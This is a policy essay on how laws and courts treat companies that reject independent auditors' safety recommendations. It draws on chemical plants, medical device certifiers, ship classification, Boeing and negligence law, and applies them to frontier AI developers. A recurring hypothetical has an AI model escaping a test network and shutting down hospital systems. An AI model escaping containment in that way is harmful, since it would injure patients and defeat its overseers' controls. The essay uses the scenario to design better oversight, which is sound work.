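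Under OSHA's guidance for inspectors, an employer may decline a recommendation from the hazard study for any of four reasons. The employer must support its reason in writing with adequate evidence.

- The analysis behind the recommendation contains important factual errors.
- The measure isn't necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors.
- Another measure would provide sufficient protection.
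- The recommendation isn't feasible.

If the team recommends an automatic valve on a chlorine tank, the plant can refuse by showing that the tank already has one or that moving the tank would protect workers just as well. Cost alone isn't one of the four grounds for refusal, although a plant might argue that an extreme cost makes the valve infeasible. These grounds come from guidance, not the regulation itself, so a plant could also ask a court to accept a fifth. But under the DSA, a platform can offer any reason, and somebody must then decide whether it is good enough.

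Documented responses don't guarantee safety. In March 2005, when the process safety standard had been in force for more than a decade, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that earlier audits and studies had identified serious problems there, but that managers' response was typically "too little, too late".

Penalties can also be small. OSHA cited Delek Refining's refinery in Tyler, Texas, partly for failing to resolve recommendations from hazard studies and findings from a compliance audit. A judge upheld six citation items and set a total penalty of $30,600, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission.

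Delek then went to a federal appeals court, which in 2016 threw out the two items about recommendations and audit findings. OSHA has six months after a violation to issue a citation. The court held that the violation occurred when the employer failed to respond promptly, and that a new one didn't occur each day the problem remained. A plant that ignored a recommendation for long enough could avoid a citation. A legislature can prevent this by making each further day without a response a new violation.

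The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has similar rules to protect people who live near the plants. In 2017 it added a requirement that a plant hire an independent auditor after certain accidents. It repealed the requirement in 2019 and restored it in March 2024, with a compliance date of May 2027. Under the 2024 version, a plant would have 90 days to respond to the auditor's findings and set a schedule for correcting deficiencies. Its board would also receive the report. But the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, so some plants may never have to hire an independent auditor.

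### Offshore operators that must act

The EU adopted its Offshore Safety Directive, 2013/30/EU, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Article 17 requires companies that run offshore oil and gas installations to have an independent verifier check their safety-critical equipment, the design of each well, and the measures for keeping the well under control.

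National law must ensure that operators "respond to and take appropriate action based on the advice" of the verifier. Operators must make available to the regulator the advice and a record of what they did about it, and keep both for six months after the operation ends. They remain responsible for safety even if the verifier found nothing wrong.

Suppose a verifier warns that the emergency blades at the top of a well may not be strong enough to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The word "appropriate" seems to let the operator choose between fitting stronger blades, using thinner pipe and changing the well's design, and presumably also lets it show that the verifier made a mistake. But if the warning is correct, an operator that only writes a memo about the high cost of new blades has responded without taking appropriate action. The requirement is therefore stricter than the DSA's rule,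 under which reasons alone can satisfy the duty to respond.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate action", so national regulators and courts have to decide whether the operator did enough. Engineers can test the blades on a piece of the same pipe, which gives those regulators and courts an advantage that AI regulators lack.

Article 17 gives the regulator access to the verifier's advice but doesn't require the operator to publish it, so outsiders can't count how often operators reject that advice, as they can for Google. Britain had independent verification offshore well before the directive, but when HSE inspected about a hundred installations there between 2004 and 2007, it found that many senior managers made poor use of the information they had about their equipment's condition.

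### Could these rules work for AI developers?

The earlier test network example shows how much the rules differ. The auditor wanted to pause the hacking tests for two months to add a second barrier, and the developer wanted to continue them with staff watching. The table assumes that each rule applies directly to the developer, although the NTSB procedure actually applies to a government department.

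| Rule borrowed from | What the developer must do | Can it continue the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Publish the weakness | Yes |
| NTSB procedure | Refuse in writing within 90 days and give reasons | Yes |
| DSA | Justify the refusal within a month and describe the monitoring | Yes |
| OSHA guidance | Show with evidence that monitoring gives sufficient protection, or prove another accepted ground | Only if the evidence is good enough |
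| Offshore directive | Take action that deals properly with the risk | Only if monitoring does so |

The only obvious change OSHA's four grounds would need is to protect the public as well as workers. They would also improve on the FRONTIER Act's procedure, which doesn't require reasons for a refusal. OSHA's approach would require the developer to produce evidence that staff could stop an escape in time, whereas the DSA's rule would let it simply say why it preferred monitoring.

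That evidence would be harder to produce for an AI model than for a chlorine valve. The developer could stage escape attempts and measure how quickly staff react, but a new model might find a faster route than the ones tested. "Sufficient protection" also assumes someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. The first DSA audits suggest that when nobody has, auditors fall back on the company's own definitions and make recommendations the company finds easy to accept.

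Deadlines would have to be shorter too. A developer with 90 days to reply could finish the two months of hacking tests before explaining why it hadn't paused them. The DSA's one-month deadline is better, but a law could also require an immediate answer when a recommendation concerns work already under way.

The market pressure behind Sarbanes-Oxley may be weaker for AI. Investors care about accounting errors because they can lose money when the errors are discovered. Most people an escaped model could hurt own no shares in the developer, and a risky test may help the developer release a better product sooner. So a legislature shouldn't expect publication to work as well as it did for financial controls.

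Developers also can't safely publish everything. The NTSB can describe a fault in a cargo hold without much danger, but a detailed account of how to escape a test network could help an attacker, or a later model that reads it. One solution is to follow the offshore rule, which lets the regulator see the full advice and the operator's response. A public summary could then give the number of recommendations the developer refused and the grounds for refusing them, without describing the weakness.

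A legislature could adapt the NTSB procedure more directly by requiring the regulator to respond to an AI auditor's most serious recommendations. The auditor would send them to the regulator as well as the developer, and the regulator would have to say publicly within a fixed time whether it planned to act. This wouldn't force the developer to do anything, but an official who did nothing about a warning would have to sign a written explanation, as the FAA did before the ValuJet crash.

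X's change of auditor is the easiest problem to anticipate with AI developers, who would probably also choose and pay their own auditors. The law could let a developer change auditors but require the new one to report on every recommendation the old one had left open. It could also require auditors to reach a conclusion even during a government investigation. Otherwise, a developer under investigation for a serious accident could hire a new auditor and publish a report with no recommendations about the systems involved.

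## When can an outside checker stop or compel a company?

An auditor can make an online platform explain itself but can't shut it down. Some outside checkers can do more, such as take a pacemaker off the European market or leave a ship without insurance. The table compares four arrangements that give the checker this kind of power with a British one in which the expert only reports and a regulator decides.

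| Field | What the checker can do | Source of the power | Who hears a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate | EU regulation, and a contract with the manufacturer | The certifier, then a court |
| Ships | Suspend or withdraw the ship's class | A contract with the owner, backed by insurers and governments | The classification society, then a court or arbitrator |
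| American companies settling criminal cases | Make recommendations that the company must adopt unless it objects | The settlement | The Justice Department |
| Boeing aircraft | Approve parts of the design for the regulator | Delegation by the regulator | The regulator |
| British financial firms | Report to the regulator | Statute | The regulator, then a tribunal |

### Certificates for medical devices

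A company that makes sticking plasters for sale in the EU can usually declare for itself that they comply with the law, but a company that makes pacemakers needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell them. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check medical devices. Most are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one.

The notified body keeps checking after it issues the certificate. Article 56(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds that a device no longer meets the legal requirements, unless the manufacturer corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must act proportionately and give reasons. *CE certificate suspended or withdrawn*, a guide from the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ), explains that a manufacturer can end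 a suspension by making the device comply, but must start the process again after a withdrawal.

If a pacemaker's battery seal leaks, the notified body can issue a binding finding that the pacemaker must meet the safety requirement, but the manufacturer can choose the remedy, such as a better glue or a new casing. The notified body doesn't need an official's permission to act, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce that the danger was imminent.

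Article 59 of the regulation also lets a national authority permit the sale of a particular device that hasn't been through the normal assessment, if its use is in the interest of public health or patients' safety.

### Challenging the certifier in court

A British case shows how hard it can be to reverse a certifier's decision quickly. RRR Manufacturing, an Australian company, sold a small portable defibrillator in the UK under a certificate from the British Standards Institution (BSI), an "approved body" (Britain's current term for a notified body). In September 2023, BSI began a review after others raised concerns about the device, including that it delivered at most 80 joules while UK guidance called for 120 to 360. BSI found that the device delivered less energy than comparable defibrillators, in some cases half as much, and that RRR had no clinical data from human patients showing that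 the lower energy worked. RRR lost an internal appeal, and BSI decided to suspend the certificate.

RRR went to the High Court, which ordered BSI to leave the certificate in place until it had decided whether the suspension was lawful. The Court of Appeal overturned that order in *British Standards Institution v RRR Manufacturing Pty Ltd* (2024). The High Court judge had given decisive weight to RRR's commercial losses and had looked for evidence that the device was unsafe. But the law required RRR to satisfy BSI that the device was safe and effective, and BSI didn't have to prove that it wasn't.

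Lord Justice Snowden added that the answer might have been different if RRR's had been the only defibrillator on the market, since one that might work could be better than none. Other certified defibrillators were available, so buyers lost little while RRR's case continued.

Even if RRR had won its main case, the court could have cancelled BSI's decision but not replaced it. RRR would probably have recovered little money, because contracts with certifiers usually limit damages to the certifier's fees, according to Taylor Wessing's *What to do in the light of new case law* (2024), a law firm's guide for manufacturers. BSI also reserved the right to argue that its relationship with RRR was purely contractual and not open to judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions. The court didn't decide that point, but Taylor Wessing thinks judicial review ought to apply because BSI's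 decision determines whether a company can sell its product.

EU law on radio equipment is clearer about appeals. The article *Appeal against decisions of notified bodies* requires every member state to make an appeal procedure available. The EU's medical device regulation sends disputes about a device's risk class to a national authority but leaves most other disputes to the notified body and the courts. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the authorities that oversee notified bodies an "ombudsperson" role in disputes between those bodies and manufacturers, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).

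### The breast implants that passed every inspection

A certifier can stop an unsafe product only if it notices the problem. The German company TÜV Rheinland first approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, in 1997. In October 2002, PIP began filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that the scandal affected about 30,000 women in France, of whom more than 18,000 had their implants removed.

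TÜV visited PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and never found a breach. PIP hid its own gel before the annual inspections, but its purchasing records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required of a notified body. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Case C-219/15, 2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job.

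The judges also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether a patient can claim damages from one.

This left open what counts as evidence. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected TÜV's argument that it had no reason to compare gel purchases with production because it had seen no warning signs. Accepting that argument would have let a certifier avoid its duty by not looking closely. TÜV's auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department, where the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) had already concluded that surprise visits would inevitably have uncovered the hidden gel.

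The Cour de cassation did limit TÜV's responsibility. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for PIP's use of the certification mark since April 2001, but the fraud didn't start until late 2002, and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004.

Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a French court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The rulings are compatible because a company can deceive an auditor who was also careless.

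### Stricter rules for certifiers

The European Union's 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to carry out surveillance audits at least once a year and to plan unannounced visits. The people who did the assessment can't make the final decision. To keep manufacturers from shopping for a lenient certifier, the regulation bars them from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose any earlier refusal. It also bars notified bodies from advertising themselves as quicker, easier or less stringent than their competitors. If a notified body fails in its duties, the authority responsible for it must suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation.

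The Commission's 2025 proposal would relax some of these requirements. Morgan Lewis says that surveillance audits would become less frequent and that notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for cause". The argument for the change is that surprise visits to honest manufacturers cost money and rarely find anything. But the "for cause" rule resembles the duty in the Schmitt case, where TÜV had cause to make a surprise visit for years and didn't recognise it. This suggests that some visits should stay random, since those don't depend on the certifier already being suspicious.

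### When a ship loses its class

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, write technical rules for ships' hulls and machinery and inspect ships against them. London insurers started the first one in the eighteenth century to find out which ships were likely to sink.

If a surveyor finds that part of a tanker's hull has corroded, the classification society imposes a "condition of class", such as replacing the steel within three months. If the owner misses the deadline, the society can suspend the ship's class, and members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) normally withdraw it after six months of suspension.

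A classification society's power over a shipowner comes from a contract, and it can't send anyone to stop the ship. But standard hull insurance ends automatically when a ship loses its class, or at the next port if the ship is at sea. An international safety convention requires ships to meet a recognised society's structural rules or equivalent national ones. Most governments also let societies issue official safety certificates on their behalf, and port inspectors can detain a ship whose certificates aren't valid. An owner who disagrees with a society's decision can ask it for a review and then go to the court or arbitrator named in the contract.

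Shipowners choose and pay their classification society, so they can leave a strict one. Suppose a strict society requires $2 million of repairs and a lenient one would accept $200,000. Switching saves the owner $1.8 million on repairs, but it is worthwhile only if the lenient society's poor reputation costs the owner less than that in higher insurance premiums and delays. European port authorities publish how often they detain ships from each society, and they inspect ships from low-performing societies more often. This gives owners a reason to choose a trusted society, so competition can raise standards as well as lower them.

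Ship classification societies that belong to IACS limit switching between societies by requiring a shipowner to finish overdue repairs before the new society issues a full certificate. EU law has had a similar rule since 2009. Such a rule would have been useful to platform regulators when X replaced an auditor that had criticized it.

Surveyors can still give way to a shipowner who stays with their classification society. In 1986 a loaded cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. The surveyor first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, but the shipowners objected to the cost, and he agreed to temporary repairs. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth around $6 million. In 1995 the House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because it feared that liability would make societies reluctant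 to survey the riskiest ships.

French courts, by contrast, convicted the Italian classification society RINA over the pollution caused when the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999. The trial court found that RINA had rushed the renewal of the ship's class under commercial pressure.

### Advice that binds unless the company objects

American prosecutors sometimes agree not to take a company to trial if it reforms itself, often over about three years. They may require the company to hire a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks the reforms. The US Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* covers monitors under these agreements and under plea deals, but not monitors appointed by judges, who fall under separate rules.

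The agreements commonly make a monitor's recommendations binding by default. In 2019, for example, the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson settled a bribery case and accepted a monitor. It had to adopt all the monitor's recommendations except any it considered "unduly burdensome, inconsistent with applicable law or regulation, impractical, excessively expensive, or otherwise inadvisable". For those, it had to object in writing within a set time and propose an alternative that would achieve the same purpose.

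If the monitor recommended, for example, that head office approve every payment to a sales agent, Ericsson could object that this would create a backlog of thousands of payments and suggest approval only above $5,000. If the monitor still disagreed, Ericsson had to consult the prosecutors, but it didn't have to carry out the recommendation in the meantime. The prosecutors could consider both sides' reasons when deciding whether Ericsson had kept the agreement.

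The Justice Department therefore settles the dispute, and its power to revive the criminal case gives the company a strong reason to cooperate. In 2023 Ericsson pleaded guilty and paid more than $206 million after prosecutors found that it had breached its agreement by withholding information. The breach did not involve rejecting a monitor's recommendation, but other companies with monitors have probably noticed the penalty.

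Some settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission require a company to do what its independent consultant decides if the two can't agree on an alternative.

Companies accept these terms because they are in trouble and a trial might be worse. The terms also expire. The Justice Department's enthusiasm for monitors has varied. Hogan Lovells' *Stericycle DPA signals more aggressive use of independent compliance monitors* describes a shift in their favour in 2021. But by 2025 the head of the department's Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, warned that monitors can "impose significant expense, stray from their core mission, and unduly interfere with business", according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*. The company pays the monitor, and a monitor who keeps finding problems can keep charging for work on them, whereas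 the usual worry about auditors is that they want to please the client.

### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can use it for passengers. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to private individuals. Anyone affected by their decisions can ask the FAA to reconsider.

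Some Boeing employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether the design of certain parts of the 737 MAX met the rules. They had the regulator's authority, but Boeing had selected them, paid them and managed their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. CBS News reports that Boeing tried not to present MCAS as a new function, because extra scrutiny might have led the FAA to require simulator training for pilots. This requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

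After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's majority staff found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the delegation system and several cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to AirInsight, an aviation website that quotes their report. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and that the concerns didn't lead to adequate design changes. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

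The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So even an independent checker inside Boeing might have been overruled.

Official inquiries disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an important part of it. But the department's inspector general reported a year later that the arrangements at Boeing didn't ensure enough independence, and an international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure. The panel and the inspector general looked specifically at the 737 MAX, so their criticism is more persuasive than the committee's general approval.

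Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, and company managers may not interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence a representative's pay and ranking for layoffs.

### A regulator between the expert and the firm

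British financial regulators can get an outside opinion without giving the outsider any power over the firm. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank or other firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", often from an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator can approve the firm's choice of expert or appoint one itself. The financial firm pays for the report in either case.

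For example, an expert might find that a bank doesn't check where its customers' money comes from and recommend that it stop accepting new customers for six months. The expert's findings serve as evidence for the regulator, which is responsible for deciding whether to ignore the recommendation, persuade the bank to follow it voluntarily, or formally restrict the bank's business. The bank can challenge a formal restriction in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court.

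Leaving the regulator to decide whether to act on an expert's findings protects firms from an overcautious expert, but the findings then have force only if the regulator has enough power and is willing to use it. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a section 166 review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment. In 2018 the FCA announced that it couldn't discipline the bank's managers, mainly because this kind of business lending was outside its remit. It had published only a summary of the review, so a parliamentary committee published the full report.

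### When has this kind of power worked?

It's hard to measure how well any of these arrangements work, because public inquiries examine failures, not successes such as a surveyor keeping a ship in port until its hull is repaired. But the failures do suggest what a checker needs.

A checker with the power to stop a company needs a technical standard that others accept. A ship's surveyor can measure a steel plate and look up how much corrosion the rules allow. BSI could compare RRR's defibrillator with others by the energy it delivered, a measure that resuscitation councils accepted. MCAS was harder to judge because its safety depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing relied on an official assumption of about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Without a settled standard, an expert can still find a serious problem, but it is harder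 to tell whether a refusal is justified or overcautious. Most judgements about frontier AI are more like assessing MCAS than measuring a steel plate.

The checker also needs a public authority that will enforce its decisions and catch its mistakes. A classification society's decision would matter less if port inspectors let ships sail without valid certificates. In the PIP case, a two-day inspection by the French regulator exposed a fraud that TÜV had missed for more than seven years. The FAA was supposed to oversee Boeing's representatives in the same way, and its failure shows that a public authority only helps if it, too, is independent of the company.

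Companies need a way to challenge a checker's mistakes, and the law has to decide whether the checker's decision applies during the challenge. RRR had to go without its certificate while its case continued, whereas Ericsson could leave a disputed recommendation alone until the prosecutors had considered it. Applying the decision immediately makes more sense when the possible harm is severe and customers have an alternative. A defibrillator that doesn't work could kill someone, while a late change to an approval form for sales agents probably won't.

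The last condition is that the checker shouldn't depend on the company it checks. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence for this than case studies. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and three colleagues described their experiment on 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The auditors in both groups came from the same pool of private firms, so the improvement came from changing who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

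## What does it cost in court to reject a finding?

An auditor with no power over a developer can still give it a written warning, which an injured person's lawyer may later read. The developer in the earlier example had a single barrier on its test network. The auditor recommended a second one, which would have cost $30 million including the delay. The developer declined in writing and had staff watch the tests instead. Suppose that six months later a model gets through a flaw in the barrier, reaches the internet before anyone can react, and shuts down a hospital group's computers. The hospitals lose $200 million, and two patients die.

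Even if no law required the developer to follow the recommendation, the hospitals and the patients' families can sue it for negligence, and its shareholders may be able to sue its directors.

### What the report can prove

In most negligence cases, the claimant's lawyers have to work out after the accident which precaution the company should have taken. Here, an expert who had seen the network had already named a precaution, estimated its cost and described how a model could escape without it. The audit report shows that the developer knew about the danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

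If the auditor also estimated the risk, the report may contain every number in the Hand formula. Suppose the auditor put the yearly chance of an escape at 1 in 20 and the likely damage at $1 billion. The expected loss would then be $50 million, so refusing a $30 million barrier would look careless. If the developer had estimated the chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss would be only $5 million and the refusal would look reasonable. Much of the trial would be about which estimate had better support at the time.

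Under the hearsay rule, a court might not accept the audit report alone as proof that the network had only one barrier, so the auditor might have to testify. But the hospitals can use the report to show that the auditor had warned the developer. They can also use the developer's written refusal, because a company generally can't object to its own statements as hearsay. The rule against using improvements made after an accident as evidence doesn't help the developer, because the auditor recommended the barrier before the accident.

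The report is less useful if the accident happened another way. If the model escaped with a password that an employee left in a file, a second barrier might have made no difference.

### When can a refusal lead to punitive damages?

Ordinary damages compensate victims for their losses, while punitive damages punish the defendant. In California, a claimant seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

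In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and it could have made the car safer for a few dollars per car. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages before the trial judge reduced the amount.

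The developer's reasons for refusing the barrier could matter as much as the refusal. If its head of research wrote, "A model could get out this way, but we can't delay the launch," a jury could treat that as conscious disregard. If she wrote instead that staff had cut the connection within two seconds in each of twelve trials, she might have been wrong, even careless, but conscious disregard would be hard to prove.

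The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that when the compensation is already large, the limit may be an amount equal to it. In this example, even punitive damages at that lower limit would add $200 million or more. SB 53's maximum penalty is much smaller, and the developer may not have violated that law. Insurance wouldn't help much, because California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages.

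### What does a good refusal look like?

Negligence law doesn't require a company to accept every recommendation. Careful engineers disagree, and a reasonable choice can turn out badly. A written refusal from before an accident can be part of the record that protects a careful developer.

A good refusal answers the auditor's objection. In the example, the auditor thought that a model could act faster than staff could respond. The developer can answer this with timed trials, but not with a promise that staff will watch carefully. It also has to keep its reasons up to date. If it ran the trials on an older model and then tested one that worked ten times as fast, the hospitals could argue that it knew its defence of the refusal no longer applied.

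If an independent verification organization (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act called the developer's response inadequate, the hospitals would have a second warning to show the jury. The developer might reply with another expert's opinion, preferably one it obtained before the accident.

Accepting the recommendation wouldn't guarantee that the developer would win in court, since even obeying a statute usually doesn't. But following a competent auditor's advice is good evidence of reasonable care, though much weaker if the developer hid relevant test results from the auditor or built the second barrier badly.

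### Can shareholders sue the directors?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the business. If they breach it, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder has to show bad faith, which can mean that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or that they had one but consciously ignored its warnings.

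*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report food safety problems to it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board minutes showed no discussion of them. Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the manuals and inspections didn't show that the board itself had tried to oversee the company's most important safety risk.

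In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors had treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Both rulings decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the lawsuits to proceed, and neither case reached a trial.

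A board that never arranges to see its auditor's reports could be in a similar position to Blue Bell's. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards the full, unredacted reports, which would avoid this. Directors who read about the single barrier and ignored it might resemble Boeing's board after the first crash. If they instead questioned the managers and honestly accepted the argument for staff monitoring, Delaware law would probably protect them even if they were wrong.

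The directors can also argue that the developer broke no law by declining advice it was free to decline. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over a major cyberattack. The court found no adequate allegation of bad faith, and the shareholders hadn't alleged that the company broke any law. The developer's shareholders would have a better case if the auditor had found that the developer was breaking its own safety framework, because SB 53 makes that unlawful.

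### Directors of public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors also have the ordinary duty of oversight, so a shareholder could bring a case like *Marchand* against them.

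Shareholders could also sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, but only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion of shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. Even if they own enough shares, the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

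The hospitals can't bring either claim unless they own shares. Public benefit status therefore mostly gives directors more freedom to accept an expensive safety recommendation, and gives outsiders no direct way to make them accept it. OpenAI's directors have less freedom to refuse one because of its cost. When Delaware's Attorney General agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in 2025, one condition was that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

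### How California's liability shield disappeared

California considered giving developers legal protection if they let an approved private body check their models. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a strong version of this idea, but Governor Newsom signed a much weaker one on 9 September 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the first version. If one of these organizations had certified a model at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The committee pointed out that it would also have protected businesses that used a certified model carelessly.

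SB 813's author then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 draft, under which a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption might not have helped developers much, because claimants already have to produce evidence of carelessness.

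The draft described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) had neither protection. Under the enacted text, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

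The table applies each version to the hospitals, assuming that the developer's model had the necessary certificate or audit.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | Consequence for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | They lose even if the developer was careless |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | They must produce contrary evidence |
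| June 2026 | No special effect | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The audit is relevant but not conclusive | Ordinary negligence law applies, and the court can consider the audit |

A law-firm article on Mondaq calls the enacted clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause probably changes little, since a judge would usually consider a competent audit relevant anyway. It doesn't specify which side the audit should help. The developer could cite the audit to show that it took safety seriously, and the hospitals could cite the recommendation that the developer rejected.

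The law doesn't require audits, and it doesn't make a company liable solely for failing to meet a standard. The software trade group BSA still worried that the bill would create an expectation that a state-designated IVO is necessary. A lawyer might ask a jury why a developer worth billions never hired one. The state doesn't have to publish its criteria for designating IVOs until 2027, so the clause is unlikely to affect a lawsuit soon.

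### Should developers get protection in return for verification?

The best argument for protection is that a voluntary audit creates evidence that can be used against the developer. If a developer never has its test network audited, the hospitals have no rejected recommendation to find, so a cautious lawyer might advise against an audit. Protection would give the developer a reason to hire an auditor. The early version of SB 813 also required certified developers to exercise "heightened care", so the public might have gained better precautions in exchange for giving up some claims.

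But a certificate can't cover problems nobody has discovered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. Under the first version of the bill, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee argued that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could help prove intentional misconduct. It also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

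Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that protection was unnecessary because a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. Its members earn money from these lawsuits, but the argument is sound. Under ordinary negligence law, a strong audit would help a developer defend itself, but a certificate alone wouldn't let a developer with a weak audit escape liability.

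A legislature could offer more limited protection, such as shielding a developer from punitive damages if it gave its auditor full access and followed the recommendations. The hospitals could still recover their $200 million if the developer had been negligent. Protection makes less sense where an audit is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois, because the developer has to hire an auditor anyway.

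### Immunity for the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVO instead of the developer. The July text from the U.S. House would make a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses caused by "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The bill would preserve generally applicable state laws, so the hospitals could presumably sue the developer for negligence.

The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a law protecting companies that make vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. The IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so obvious and serious that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and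 can't demand documents from the IVO until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Suppose the IVO had approved the single barrier after barely looking at it, and the escape had caused $2 billion of damage. Carelessness isn't willful misconduct, so neither the hospitals nor the families could recover from the IVO. If the IVO had deliberately lied in its report, the families might have a claim, but the hospitals still wouldn't, because the exception doesn't cover property damage.

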